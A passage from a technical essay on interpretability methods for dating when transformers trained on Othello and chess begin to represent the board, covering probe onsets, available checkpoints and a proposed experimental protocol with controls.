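To follow the representation, they projected the activations onto random subspaces and measured the *critical dimension*, the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear boundary could still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower number means the classes are easier to separate. The critical dimension fell throughout training, including before accuracy on new examples began to rise. Roughly 20 to 80% of the total fall on training examples came before that point, as did 5 to 50% of the fall on test examples.

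Meanwhile, the activations were better suited to an output matrix that fitted the training examples. Chou and colleagues measured how closely similarity between inputs' activations matched similarity between their labels. Before generalization, the match was much better for training examples than for new ones, and this difference shrank as the network generalized. The difference was much smaller in networks trained so that they did not grok.

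At the low end of the test range, only 5% of the improvement on new examples comes before the change in behaviour, so the two dates may not be far apart. The analysis also covers only the last layer and measures the separation of the task's answers, so it doesn't show when an earlier layer first held an intermediate state such as a board position.

Delayed generalization can also result from an unusual training setup. In a known example with handwritten digits, the original researchers multiplied the initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. With ordinary settings, the delay disappeared. Chou and colleagues found that the accuracy of a linear probe fell during the delay, so training was making the representation worse. A late rise in a network's accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the network had already formed a good representation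 before the rise.

### Legal moves when the board is given

*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) trains a transformer with 270 million parameters to choose the move preferred by the chess engine Stockfish. The model's input describes the current position, so the model doesn't have to infer the board.

The model still learned the rules in stages. In one example position, it first put its probability on moves by its own side's pieces and only later chose the right piece. Across the test positions, its top choice became legal in ordinary positions first, then in unusual ones, such as boards with three white queens. It then began to give high probability to all the legal moves, again in ordinary positions first.

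Legal-move accuracy can therefore lag because the network is still learning the rules, even if it already represents the board. The date also depends on the measure, because making the top choice legal requires much less information than ranking all N legal moves above every illegal one. Nanda and colleagues reported that applying the output matrix after just the first layer of the fully trained Othello-GPT gave a legal top move about 78% of the time. A study that measures only whether the top move is legal could therefore date legal play too early.

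### Which Othello checkpoints exist?

Nanda's *Othello-GPT-Transformer-Lens*, a public copy of the original Othello-GPT weights, contains two finished models and no intermediate checkpoints. The model card for *MetaOthello* lists seven models, each with checkpoints after 1, 5, 50, 150 and 250 epochs. Four of these models were trained on one game each, including one on standard Othello, and the other three were trained on two games each.

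These checkpoints could reveal a very long onset gap, but probably not a short one. The standard model trains on 20 million games per epoch and 4,096 games per step, so the first checkpoint comes after about 4,900 steps and the second after about 24,400. If both probes pass 90% by the first checkpoint, the gap could be anything up to 4,900 steps. If only the nonlinear probe passes at the first checkpoint and both pass by the second, the gap could be anything up to 24,400 steps.

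The released probes are all linear and predict mine, yours or empty, so a dating study would need to train its own. The researchers trained each model only once, so there is no way to tell how much the onsets vary between training runs. But the training code and data are public, and others can train new copies and save checkpoints more often.

### A protocol for dating the board

A study designed to explain the onset gap could work as follows:

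1. Train five copies of the network on standard Othello from different random weights. Save each one at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096, and then about every 5,000 steps until legal-move accuracy levels off.
2. Set aside 100,000 games for the probes and use the same games at every checkpoint. Put whole games in either the training set or the test set.
3. At every checkpoint and layer, train linear probes and MLPs with 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 hidden units per square. Build a linear path into each MLP. Train every probe on both the absolute and the relative target.
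4. Record the random-network baseline for every probe, and plot the floor from simple input features alongside the scores at every checkpoint. Also train each probe on a clean record of the moves instead of the activations.
5. Find the onsets at 85, 90 and 95%. If the floor is 80%, these thresholds are a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the floor to a perfect score.
6. Edit the board at each checkpoint, using 1,000 reachable and 1,000 unreachable positions. Choose the strength and layers of the edits on separate positions, and compare them with random edits of the same size.
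7. Plot legal-move accuracy on the same axis as the probe and edit scores. Include both the top move and the full set of legal moves, and separate positions before and after move 30.

Splitting by whole games matters because neighbouring positions in a game share most of their discs. Li and colleagues split individual positions at random, so positions from the same game could appear in both the training and test sets. This could favour a nonlinear probe with enough capacity to memorize them.

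The checkpoints bound the onset gap. If the nonlinear onset falls between steps 512 and 1,024 and the linear onset between steps 2,048 and 4,096, the gap is between 1,024 and 3,584 steps. Running all five networks shows whether the order is consistent and how much of the difference comes from chance.

NoMidFlip offers another control, similar to Jin and Rinard's altered program meanings. Some move sequences are legal under both rule sets but produce different boards. The boards can first differ when a move traps at least three discs in a line, because standard Othello flips all of them and NoMidFlip flips only the outer two. Researchers could give such sequences to a network trained only on standard Othello, train probes for each of the two boards, and score them on the squares where the boards differ. If the probes for the standard board scored clearly higher, that would suggest the network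 has computed that board.

The edit score needs a correction early in training, when the network makes many mistakes even without an edit. Let e be its average error on the original boards, E₀ the error when its unedited predictions are scored against the edited boards, and E the error after the edit. The share of the possible improvement is then

(E₀ − E) / (E₀ − e).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that e is 5.0, E₀ is 6.0 and E is 5.2. The edit then removes 13% of the errors, which is 80% of the possible improvement. At step 0, E₀ and e will be nearly equal because the predictions fit neither board, so the score will be meaningless.

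### What would each pattern suggest?

The linear probe for black and white will probably never cross 90%, so the most useful comparison is on mine and yours:

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The nonlinear probe leads on black and white, but both probes cross together on mine and yours | The choice of labels |
| A 4- or 16-unit MLP leads the linear probe on mine and yours at every layer, does much worse on the NoMidFlip board, and supports successful edits | A nonlinear representation that later becomes linear |
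| Only the wide MLPs lead, they do about as well on the NoMidFlip board or a clean record of moves, and edits through them fail | The probe's own computation |
| All the probes start to improve together, but the gap grows with the threshold | Differences in probe strength, with no change in format |
| Legal-move accuracy rises before any probe or edit score | Shortcuts that don't need the full board |

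The NoMidFlip control is inconclusive if the network keeps a clear record of the moves after computing the board. In that case, editing the encoded board would be more informative, especially if the edit changed the predictions while the record of moves stayed the same.

The date of the first successful edit also helps decide which onset should count. If edits through a small MLP work thousands of steps before a linear probe can read the board at any layer, the network is already using a nonlinear code, and the linear onset marks a later change of format. If the linear probe succeeds first and edits work only later, the network may have computed the board before learning to use it. Repeating the edits at other strengths and layers would help rule out the possibility that the network used the board earlier and the first edits missed it.
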